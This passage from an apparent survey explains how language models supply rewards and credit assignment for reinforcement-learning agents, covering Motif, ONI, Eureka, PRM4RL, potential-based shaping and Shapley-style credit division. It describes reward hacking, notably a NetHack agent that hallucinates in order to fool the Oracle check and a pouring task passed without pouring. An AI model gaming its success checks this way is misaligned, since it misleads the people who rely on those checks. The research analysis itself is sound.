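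The agent had found another way to collect the reward. It survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kills the mold and eats the corpse. While the agent hallucinates, it sees other monsters as random characters from the game. It stays close to a monster without attacking until the monster happens to look like the Oracle. The task's software checks only whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it records a success.

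The researchers use the term misalignment by composition for cases where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour, but an agent that optimises their sum behaves in unwanted ways. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to fight and survive but had no particular reason to hallucinate an Oracle. The environment reward gave it that reason, but an agent trained on the environment reward alone never became capable enough to earn it this way.

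This also suggests, more simply, that the environment reward was faulty from the start, but the fault stayed hidden while the agents were weak. Testing each reward separately would not have revealed it.

The 30% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent found the real Oracle. In a repaired version of the task, where success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif combined with the environment reward still succeeded, but less often.

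### Rewarding the rise in the score

Motif rewards the agent for the state it is in, so the agent can sometimes get more reward by waiting than by finishing the task. Suppose a score model gives the robot's starting corner 0, the square beside the charger 7, and the charger itself 8. If the score is the reward, the robot receives 7 for every step it waits beside the charger, but moving onto the charger gives it 8 only once because the episode then ends.

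Lin and colleagues reward the change in score instead:

rₜ = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

Waiting now earns 0, and stepping onto the charger earns 1. Moving away and back earns −1 and then 1, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, and the total reward is the final score minus the starting score.

That total is the same whether the robot takes eight moves or eighty, so the agent also needs an incentive to finish quickly. In the main experiments, the researchers subtracted a constant for each step, except in a robot-arm task that had its own penalty on force. In the locked-door grid world, the potential-difference reward worked with a wide range of step penalties, many of which stopped the agent from learning the task when the score itself was the reward.

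The potential-difference reward also handles inconsistent answers well. If the model's answers split 2–2 on whether a move is an improvement, the two states get the same score and the agent receives no reward for the move. If the score itself were the reward, the agent might still receive 7 in both states.

But asking the model repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. If it prefers the wrong state in all four answers, the agent receives as strong a reward for the wrong move as it would for a right one. Repeated queries measure only how consistent the answers are, which also depends on how the software samples them. Motif used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls randomness, and at such a low setting repeated queries would mostly return the same answer.

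In the experiments, the harm done by wrong labels depended on the type of error. Lin and colleagues randomly reversed some correct labels in a grid world with two locked doors. When labels were 60% accurate, agents failed with one label per pair of situations but came close to the best possible result with ten. This is expected if errors are independent, because ten such votes produce a correct majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a wrong majority 17% of the time, while a single vote is wrong 40% of the time.

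A real model's errors may not be independent when it is asked about the same pair repeatedly. But Mixtral, an open model that was right on 60 to 76% of grid-world pairs, produced better agents when asked five times per pair in all four tasks where the researchers tried this, so some of its errors must have varied from one answer to the next.

Those four tasks did not include Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for which the prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. With labels from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, the potential-difference reward did worse than the score itself. The researchers suspect that these labels rewarded the robot for going faster when it only needed to keep moving forward without falling. If so, collecting more votes would not have corrected the mistake.

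Lin and colleagues' prompts also ask for something between a comparison and a score. The model reads two consecutive states and answers whether moving from the first to the second is "a good transition", which is close to a yes-or-no verdict on a single step. Lin's later thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), extended the method to teams by ranking states from each agent's own point of view.

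### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide an agent, can easily change what the agent should do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it circled its starting point.

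Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment reward, where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that was best for the environment reward is then still best for the sum, and the reverse also holds. The reason is that the added terms cancel when the agent sums them over time:

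γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ( γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ) + … = −Φ(s₀)

What remains depends only on the starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. A poor choice of Φ can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer adds F to the environment reward and does not replace that reward.
- Φ depends only on the state, and it stays fixed.
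- F contains the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return.
- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state where no further reward is available.

When an episode ends, a term containing the final state's potential is left over. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes this term.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, any added reward not based on a potential may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the environment reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that for several learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is, so it changes where learning starts without changing the goal.

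None of the LLM methods meets all the theorem's conditions. Motif and ONI keep the environment reward but add a score rather than a difference of potentials. Motif's count correction also depends on the history of the episode, and ONI's reward changes during training. RL-VLM-F replaces the environment reward, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The potential-difference reward looks closest, but it lacks the discount factor, and Lin and colleagues do not add it to an environment reward. Some algebra shows why the missing discount factor matters:

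σ(s′) − σ(s) = [ γσ(s′) − σ(s) ] + (1 − γ)σ(s′)

The part in square brackets has the form of F, so it does not affect which policy is best. The rest is the score multiplied by a small constant. In a task that never ends, the potential-difference reward therefore has the same best policies as the plain score. The two differ when an episode can end, as with the robot that waits beside its charger. The theorem cannot explain the method's success in the grid worlds, because F with no environment reward would make every policy equally good.

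If a designer fixed the score model before training, kept the environment reward and added γσ(s′) − σ(s) to it, even consistent mistakes by the language model would affect only how quickly the agent learns. But this method would also preserve any flaws in the environment reward. In NetHack's Oracle task, the agent would still have been rewarded for a hallucinated Oracle.

### What the queries cost

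ONI's language model would have taken more than five years to label every step of the training run at the speed it labelled captions. All the comparison methods avoid this by training a network on a limited number of labels, but they differ in when the language model supplies the labels.

| System | What the model compares | When it labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Two game messages | Once, before training | 500,000 pairs |
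| ONI, ranking version | Two game messages | During training | Fewer than with single messages |
| Lin and colleagues | Two consecutive states | Once, before training | 1,000 to 6,000 pairs, asked once each |
| RL-VLM-F | Two images | During training | Up to 500 to 20,000 pairs, depending on the task |

Researchers can reuse a fixed set of labels for any number of agents and inspect it before training starts. But collecting the situations to compare can take more work than labelling them. Motif needed a billion steps of play by agents that already had a usable reward, the game score. Zheng and colleagues point out that many sparse-reward tasks have no such reward, and that the labelling itself can take several days of GPU time. Robotics projects can sometimes start from existing recordings. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies RL-VLM-F's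 labelling to a fixed set of images, then trains a policy from the recorded data.

ONI needs no such dataset, because it labels whatever the agent encounters. Labelling slows training only a little, from about 32,000 steps per second to 30,000, or to 26,000 if a classifier learns from the labels at the same time. The version with a classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well.

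Many of the labels were unnecessary. ONI performed about the same whether the language model ran on one processor or four, and its classifier still worked with only one label in a hundred. Motif's performance dropped little when its dataset was cut to about 100,000 pairs, but collapsed at a few tens of thousands.

Labelling during training also lets the critic judge behaviour that emerges after training begins. Motif's score network never receives new labels, so it has to extrapolate to score messages missing from its data. ONI can send new messages to the language model for labelling, but the reward then changes while the agent is learning from it.

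## What changes when the model writes the reward function as code?

A language model can avoid most of these queries by writing a program that computes the reward. The reward function then stays fixed while the agent learns, and the model chooses a formula instead of evaluating particular behaviour. It chooses the formula before it has any data on how the agent behaves, so most systems let it revise the program after a round of training.

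### The loop

The model reads a description of the task and the environment, including the names of the variables its code can use. It then writes a reward function, usually in Python, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an agent on it. During training, software records how well the agent does the task and how much each part of the reward contributes. The model reads these statistics and writes a new version of the reward function.

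As an invented example, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second should drive to a charger and park there. The environment exposes the robot's velocity and the vector from the robot to the charger. The model's first attempt might be:

```
def reward(to_charger, velocity):
    near  = exp(-length(to_charger))
    speed = 0.5 * length(velocity)
    return near + speed
```

The first term is 1 at the charger and falls with distance. The second rewards fast driving and is 1 at top speed. Although each term looks sensible alone, training on their sum produces a robot that circles the charger, because a parked robot gets 1 per step at the charger while one circling at top speed half a metre away gets exp(−0.5) + 1, or about 1.61.

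The statistics show the problem. The speed term climbs to its maximum, the nearness term levels off at about 0.6, and the robot never parks. The model can repair the program by counting only the part of the velocity that points towards the charger:

```
    speed = 0.5 * dot(velocity, to_charger) / (length(to_charger) + 0.01)
```

The 0.01 prevents a division by zero. Circling now earns about 0.61 per step and parking still earns 1. Driving away earns a negative amount, so the robot cannot gain by backing off and returning.

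### Three systems from 2023

The earliest of the well-known systems gave the model little freedom. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, had GPT-4 fill in a template. Asked to make a robot dog stand on two feet, the model first describes the posture, with the torso pitched up by 90 degrees and the body and front feet 0.7 metres high. Given a second prompt, it turns this description into calls to ready-made reward functions. Each function penalises the distance from a target, so for a body height h and a target ψ the reward is −w(h − ψ)², where w is a weight.

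The system chooses actions with a planner instead of training a policy. The planner repeatedly computes the best short sequence of actions for the current reward, so the user sees the result at once and can ask for changes. The system reliably solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model could only combine ready-made skills.

Ready-made reward terms cannot describe every task. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that an adapted version of Language to Rewards worked on only two of their tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark, partly because it represents an object as a single point and so cannot describe the surface of a chair. Their own system has GPT-4 write the reward function in unrestricted Python. They give the model a description of the environment as Python classes, some useful functions and sometimes an expert's program for a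 similar task.

Free-form code can use "if" statements to reward a task in stages, such as approaching an object, grasping it and lifting it. Expert-written rewards with their "if" statements removed still worked on three simple tasks but failed on three more difficult ones. Agents trained with GPT-4's reward code learned about as well as or better than those trained with the experts' rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

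In Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained agent and writes feedback, which the model uses to revise the reward program. In one task, the robot had to place one cube on another and let go, but it never let go. The first program gave up to 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for a released cube at rest. While a released cube was still moving, however, the reward dropped to 1 at most, which may have discouraged the robot from opening its gripper. After a person wrote that the robot should release the cube, the model raised the reward for a released cube to 10, and the robot sometimes succeeded. When the first program came from a prompt with an expert example, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

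*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the feedback. GPT-4 reads the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward programs. The software trains an agent on each and measures its success with a fitness function F, which the user must supply. The best program goes back to the model with a record of how each of its components changed during training. The prompt advises the model on how to use this record, for instance by rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that barely changes. A search lasts five rounds, and five searches per task produce 400 programs. When the model received the values of F but not the record, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

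Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, its rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in another. That makes 24 of 29, so the 83% seems to include ties.

The researchers used training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it selected its programs with the same measure that determined the final scores, and the human designers may not have optimised for that measure so directly. Eureka did better still when its search began from the human reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

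### What code gains and loses

A reward program takes almost no compute to run. Most of the compute goes into searching for a good program, because the only way to test one is to train an agent on it. In Text2Reward, training one agent took between half an hour and ten hours. Eureka could test hundreds of programs because its simulator runs many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor.

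A program without random elements also returns the same reward whenever it gets the same input, and reading its code can reveal faults that don't show up in training statistics. The final program for the cube task includes a bonus of 3 for opening the gripper, but the lines that award it run only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot can never earn it.

Automatic checks catch only programs that fail to run, so they would miss the reward that makes the robot circle its charger. Xie and colleagues inspected 100 programs from each of two prompts and found that 10 to 13% contained errors, including references to variables that did not exist. Running the code and returning the error messages to the model brought the rate close to zero.

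Because code is consistent, a faulty reward formula is wrong in the same way at every step. The agent can learn to exploit the error, and running the program again does not correct it.

Reward code is also limited to the variables that the environment exposes, and Eureka's prompt tells the model not to introduce others. If a simulator has no variable for spilled water, the code cannot penalise spilling, although a model that takes images as input might detect it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that code may not cover every aspect of a reward, and they assume that other software has already located the objects.

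### Who judges the candidates?

A search over reward programs needs a measure of success that is separate from the rewards. Each program sets its own scale, so rewards earned under different programs are not comparable. The circling robot earns 1.61 per step under the faulty program, while the parked robot earns 1 under the repaired one, so a search that kept the program with the highest reward would keep the faulty one.

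This is why Eureka requires F. F is often much easier to write than a dense reward, because it only has to recognise success, not guide the agent there. For opening a cabinet, F is one line that checks whether the door has moved far enough. But F can be wrong too. In one of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F checks only that the spout is close to the bucket, so an agent can get a perfect score without pouring anything.

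F is also a weaker gold-standard check after a search has used it to choose among 80 programs, because the search favours programs that exploit F's flaws even though F is not part of the agent's reward. Ma and colleagues tested an alternative on a simulated humanoid, for which F measured forward progress. A person described what was wrong with its running, and the model revised the reward based on those comments. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the new gait to the one Eureka had produced with F, although the new gait was slightly slower.

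*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system designed to work without F or human feedback. Given a plain-language description of the task, the language model proposes a measure of success, then writes code that computes it from recorded behaviour and ranks the candidate reward programs. Three of these analysers vote on the best program in each round.

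The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, then scored the final programs with measures they wrote themselves. The table gives the results on random seeds not used in the search. Lower scores are better for the first two tasks.

| Task and measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
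|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat the simulator's own reward on four tasks and Eureka's best run on three. On average, though, both systems did worse than the simulator's reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they used their own hand-written measures, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary, to identify the best of the ten runs and to decide how many analysers the system should have.

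The search was more reliable on some tasks when it was given the hand-written measures. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The averages also make Eureka's 2023 results look less dependable, although this version used a much smaller model, half as many candidates per round and one search at a time instead of five. A stronger model might write better measures of success, but a user could not tell whether it had without an independent check.

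### Getting more from each search

Two systems from 2026 keep the measure of success and try to search more efficiently. In Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, the language model writes several versions of each term in the reward. The software compares them as text and, using a second model, by meaning. The term's uncertainty is

U = 1 − max( text similarity, similarity of meaning )

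If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.85, U is 0.15. The model rewrites the terms with high uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one, then tunes the numbers in each term separately.

On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, the method scored 5.62 and Eureka scored 2.66, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of the human-written reward. On 20 two-handed tasks, the method succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for the human rewards. With the uncertainty scores, it needed 20% less training to reach a given performance.

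Low uncertainty means only that the versions are similar, and they may all contain the same mistake. Tuning the terms separately requires a performance measure for each, so the method needs more measures than Eureka does. It could also miss faults like the circling robot's, which appear only when the terms are added together. Mo tests the recombined reward in simulation, but that test still depends on a measure of success.

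*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a model can lose a part that worked when it rewrites a whole program. MLREF stores the parts as separate modules in a pool and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. The model can add, delete or revise modules. The weights depend partly on the model's assessment and partly on how closely each module's reward rose and fell with F during earlier training. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

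With a similar number of training runs, MLREF averaged 3.288 on seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, 25.2% above the best earlier system. On ten manipulation tasks, its average success rate was 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka. Despite its higher averages, MLREF was best on only two of the manipulation tasks, while Eureka was best on five. MLREF was best on four of the seven locomotion tasks.

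The choice of language model mattered more than any single part of the design. In tests on three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced performance to 41% of the full system's, on average, while removing the module pool reduced it to 73%. The reduced versions of the system also often chose programs that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test, which used longer training and new random seeds. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to select some programs that scored well by luck.

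### Rewarding progress through stages

In PRM4RL, the model writes a measure of progress instead of a complete reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o divide each task into stages, such as moving to an object and grasping it. In the same response, the model writes one function that identifies the current stage and another, Φ, that gives the overall progress. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

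γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ is a success

Suppose γ is 0.99. If progress rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the agent earns about 0.09. If it drops the object and progress falls from 2.5 to 0.8, it loses about 1.71.

This is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, added to a sparse reward for success. Unlike the comparison methods, PRM4RL keeps both the success reward and the discount factor, and Φ does not change during training, so an error in Φ should only slow learning. However, the published formula omits the condition that the progress of a final state is set to zero.

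On two difficult manipulation tasks, PRM4RL succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the systems it was compared with stayed below 15%. When the researchers used Φ itself as the reward, success rose at first and then declined, even as the reward kept rising. The likely cause is the same incentive that kept the robot waiting beside its charger.

PRM4RL needs no search, so it has no candidates to rank, but it still needs a success check, which is now part of the reward. If the bonus came from the kettle task's F, the best policy would still be to hold the spout near the bucket, with or without water.

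This kind of check also cannot show which member of a team was responsible for its success. In QLLM and LaRe, a language model writes code to divide credit among the agents, and judging that code requires a standard for what each agent's share should be.

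## What would a correct division of credit among agents be?

A critic's division of credit can be checked against two established measures, the difference reward and the Shapley value. An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. Its Shapley value is the amount it adds to the team's result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. The two measures can disagree. For example, if either of two agents could have opened a door alone, each has a difference reward of zero but a Shapley value of half the reward for opening it. Anyone checking a critic must therefore first decide what the credit will be used for.

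### Two definitions

Let G be the team's result and G₋ᵢ the result without agent i. The difference reward, as Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, define it, is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Removing an agent makes sense in some applications, such as air traffic management, but *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it is often impossible. Designers then compare the agent's action with a default action, such as standing still, or with the average over its possible actions.

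The Shapley value comes from a 1953 theory of how partners should divide what they earn together. Let v(C) be the result that a group C would achieve by itself. The agents join one at a time, and each receives the change in the result when it joins. Averaging over all orders of n agents gives, in the form used by *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025),

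φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that excludes agent i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. If an empty team achieves nothing, the values add up to the whole team's result. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that never changes the result gets nothing. In *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2024) extends the value to tasks with many steps and includes these properties among the criteria for a fair division.

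### Two agents and two switches

Suppose two agents each stand beside a switch, and the team earns 1 if a door opens. An absent agent counts as not pressing its switch. The table shows the credit when both agents press.

| | Door needs both switches | Either switch opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Result if none, one or both press | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Difference rewards | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

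If the door needs both switches, it stays shut when either agent is removed, so each agent's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If one switch is enough, the door still opens when either agent is removed, so each difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over the two orders in which the agents can join. The last agent to join adds 1 if both switches are needed, and the first adds 1 if one is enough. Each agent is first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both tasks.

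When the door needs both switches, an agent learns under either measure to press if its partner presses. But the difference reward in this case equals the team reward for every combination of actions, so it makes the task no easier to learn. If neither agent is pressing, neither gains by pressing alone.

When one switch is enough, an agent whose partner presses has a difference reward of 0 whether it presses or not. Its Shapley value is 1/2 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. This distinction matters if each press subtracts 0.1 from the team's reward. The best result is then 0.9, with one agent pressing. When both press, the result is 0.8 and each difference reward is 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1, which discourages the redundant press. Both agents might stop at once, but then each would get a difference reward of 0.9 by starting again. The Shapley values when both press are 0.4 each, and an agent that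 stops pressing gets 0. Agents trained on Shapley values would therefore both keep pressing, and the team would stay at 0.8.

### Three demands on a division

This example separates three things that people may want from a division of credit:

- The shares add up to the team reward.
- An agent that raises its own share never lowers the team's result. Researchers call this alignment or factoredness.
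- An agent's share depends mainly on its own actions, not on what its teammates do. Researchers call this sensitivity or learnability.

In *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) define measures of alignment and sensitivity. For alignment, they vary one agent's situation and count how often its reward and the team's result move in the same direction. For sensitivity, they divide how much an agent's reward changes when that agent changes by how much it changes when all the other agents do.

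| Reward for each agent | Adds up | Aligned | Sensitive to own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full team reward | No | Yes | Poorly, in a large team |
| An equal part of the team reward | Yes | Yes | Poorly, in a large team |
| What the agent would achieve alone | Not in general | No | Fully |
| Difference reward | No | Yes | Usually more than the team reward |
| Shapley value | Yes | No | Often more than the team reward |

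The difference reward is aligned because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The team reward is aligned too, but Yliniemi and colleagues note that in a team of 100 an agent may control only about 1% of that reward. If the agent does nothing while its teammates improve, its reward rises, and training reinforces doing nothing.

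Small changes to a reward formula can break alignment. Agogino and Tumer simulated 30 rovers observing points of interest, where only the closest observation of each point counted. Their definition of the difference reward subtracts what the next-closest rover would have collected, but the simplified formula they print gives the closest rover the full value. For example, a rover might leave a point worth 3, which no other rover is watching, for a point where another rover is already collecting 9.9. If it gets slightly closer than that rover and collects 10, the simplified formula raises its reward from 3 to 10, even though the team loses 2.9. The correct difference reward falls from 3 to 0.1. The simplified rewards add up to the team's result, so that property doesn't guarantee alignment.

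In economics, requiring shares to add up to the total can conflict with good incentives. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that controlling free riding may require payments that do not add up to the team's output. The conflict arises because workers bear the cost of their own effort. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sketches the proof. Each worker puts in the right effort only if they receive the full value of the last unit they produce, but shares that add up to the output can pay out that unit only once. Agents that all maximise the same team reward have no private costs, so an equal split leaves their incentives intact. The conflict returns if a designer penalises each agent separately for the energy it uses.

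The best argument for Shapley values applies when the agents' shares must add up to the total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent gains by changing only its own action. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* proves that, among rules whose shares add up to the total, only weighted versions of the Shapley value guarantee a stable outcome in every game of the kind it studies. The 2014 paper also shows that rules based on marginal contributions, like the difference reward, guarantee stability even though their shares need not add up to the total. A stable outcome may not be the best one, as in the example of the two agents pressing for a total of 0.8. Training an agent requires only that better actions earn more, so the shares need not add up for that purpose.

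### How established methods estimate credit

Computing a difference reward usually takes an extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this with a method called COMA. During training, a central value network estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows if the team takes the joint action a in state s. Agent i's advantage is

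Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions b, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that its policy chooses b. The subtracted term, called a counterfactual baseline, is the expected return if the others act as they did and agent i acts as it usually does. It requires no default action, and it leaves the training objective unchanged in expectation.

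Suppose the door needs both switches, the partner presses, and the agent presses half the time. The baseline is 0.5, so pressing has an advantage of 0.5 and not pressing has −0.5. Once the agent presses 90% of the time, the advantage of pressing falls to 0.1. COMA measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so an agent that reliably does the useful thing gets almost no credit for it.

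Value decomposition works differently. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN, which represents the team's value as a sum:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ comes from a network that receives only agent i's observations and action. The networks train together on the team reward, and afterwards each agent picks the action with the highest value from its own network. In one test, two agents carried objects to a drop-off point, and the team earned 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Although the reward was not labelled with the agent that earned it, an agent's value rose as it approached a delivery.

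A sum cannot represent the door that needs both switches. If training covers all four combinations of actions equally, the best fit gives 0.75 when both agents press and −0.25 when neither does, instead of 1 and 0. The agents still choose correctly, but such errors can mislead them when they compare this door with another option. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a game in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One agent first chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 7 and a joint task that gives 8 if both agents then act correctly, and 0 or 1 otherwise. VDN valued success in the joint task at 6.51 instead of 8, so it chose the safe option.

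Their own method, QMIX, valued it at 8. It replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, that combines the agents' values. None of its weights is negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's:

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This condition, called monotonicity, ensures that the agents' separate best choices also maximise the team's estimated value. Another network sets the weights from the full state of the environment, so they can change with the situation.

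QMIX can represent both doors, but it cannot represent the one-switch door if each press carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent should then press only if its partner does not, so no single ranking of its actions is always right. In general, QMIX cannot fully represent tasks where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

The individual values in VDN and QMIX are also poor references for checking a critic. In VDN, adding 5 to one agent's values and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the team's value unchanged, so the training data cannot determine how large each agent's credit should be. The values only need to rank each agent's actions well.

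### Sparse rewards and idle agents

On 14 combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II, QMIX won more often than VDN, COMA or agents that learned independently. However, the default reward there is dense, with points for damage and kills as well as a bonus for winning. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that value decomposition does less well when rewards are sparse.

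These methods can divide only the reward the team receives. Every reward is zero before the team's first success, so COMA and QMIX can't yet learn which actions are better. First successes also become much rarer as teams grow, because N agents with |A| actions each have |A|^N joint actions at every step (*Generative World Models of Tasks*, 2025). For example, a robot moving at random on a five-by-five grid would reach its charger in eight moves about once in 940 attempts. Two such robots on separate grids would both succeed about once in 880,000 attempts. An LLM reward critic could help because it can credit an agent for walking to its switch before the door has ever opened.

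Even after rewards start to arrive, a larger team may need more experience to learn from them. Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, methods that use only a team reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents.

Another common failure is an idle agent, usually called a "lazy agent". Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two footballers rewarded for their team's goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's average result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. VDN did not always prevent this. In a version of the carrying task with one narrow corridor, an agent became idle unless both agents shared network weights, which let each learn from the other's experience.

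Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, found that idle agents harm both exploration and the use of what a team has already learned. They define a fully lazy agent as one whose actions have no effect on the external state, the part of the environment outside the agents. Their method predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and gives extra reward for making a difference. It improved results on sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and a football game. But an agent can change its surroundings without helping, and they acknowledge that their definition may not cover every kind of laziness. The method could also penalise a robot that waits beside a heavy object for its partner. Sometimes idling is the best choice, as with the door that needs only one switch pressed, if pressing carries a penalty.

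### Checking a division against replays

Simulator replays can check the credit for a single step, and they can also supply reference values for dividing credit among agents. The software replaces one agent's action with a default and compares the results, averaging over repeated runs if outcomes vary by chance. For two agents, 50 steps and 20 repetitions, this takes 2,000 altered replays, plus those with the original actions. Shapley values require a result for every possible group of agents, or 1,024 groups for ten agents. Methods that learn these group values can become unstable, so *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training the shares directly to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value.

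*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, describes its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it computes a difference reward. For each worker agent, it subtracts the score with that agent masked out from the score with it included. For the door that needs both switches, this would give each agent 1 instead of its Shapley value of 1/2.

Difference rewards also depend on the choice of default action. If the default is to press, each agent's difference reward for that door falls from 1 to 0. An agent that stopped pressing would get −1, so pressing is still better by 1. A check on a training signal should therefore compare the credit for an agent's different actions in the same situation, not the raw numbers.

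A replay must also specify how the teammates behave. If the software repeats their recorded actions, the door stays shut when one agent is missing. If their policies can respond, a teammate may walk over and press the second switch, and the missing agent gets less credit. Blame for a failure is even harder to divide. If neither agent presses when the door needs both, changing one agent's action alone does not open it, so both difference rewards are 0 and neither agent is blamed.

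The correct division therefore depends on its purpose. Difference rewards suit training, while Shapley values suit dividing a fixed total. A critic that gave each agent half the reward at each door would match the Shapley values exactly, but at each door it would differ from the difference rewards by 1/2 for every agent. Its scores would also not show that one of the two presses at the second door was unnecessary.

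## How do language models divide a team's reward, and does it work?

Researchers have used language models to divide team rewards in four ways. The model can give each agent a number, compare situations from each agent's point of view, write code that measures an agent's behaviour, or write the function that combines the agents' values. With each method, teams learned faster or scored higher than teams trained with the standard methods the researchers chose for comparison. There is much less evidence that the models divided the rewards correctly. Only one research group tested whether the division itself helped, and no group checked its model's credits against difference rewards or Shapley values calculated for the same behaviour. The agents in these studies are all small neural networks that play games or control simulated objects.

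### Giving each agent a number

LLM-MCA is the method that Nagpal and colleagues built around a central language model. Its base prompt has four parts:

- the rules of the environment, the team's goal and what earns reward
- the kind of data that the model will receive
- definitions of common problems in teamwork, with an example trajectory
- the model's role and the format of its answer

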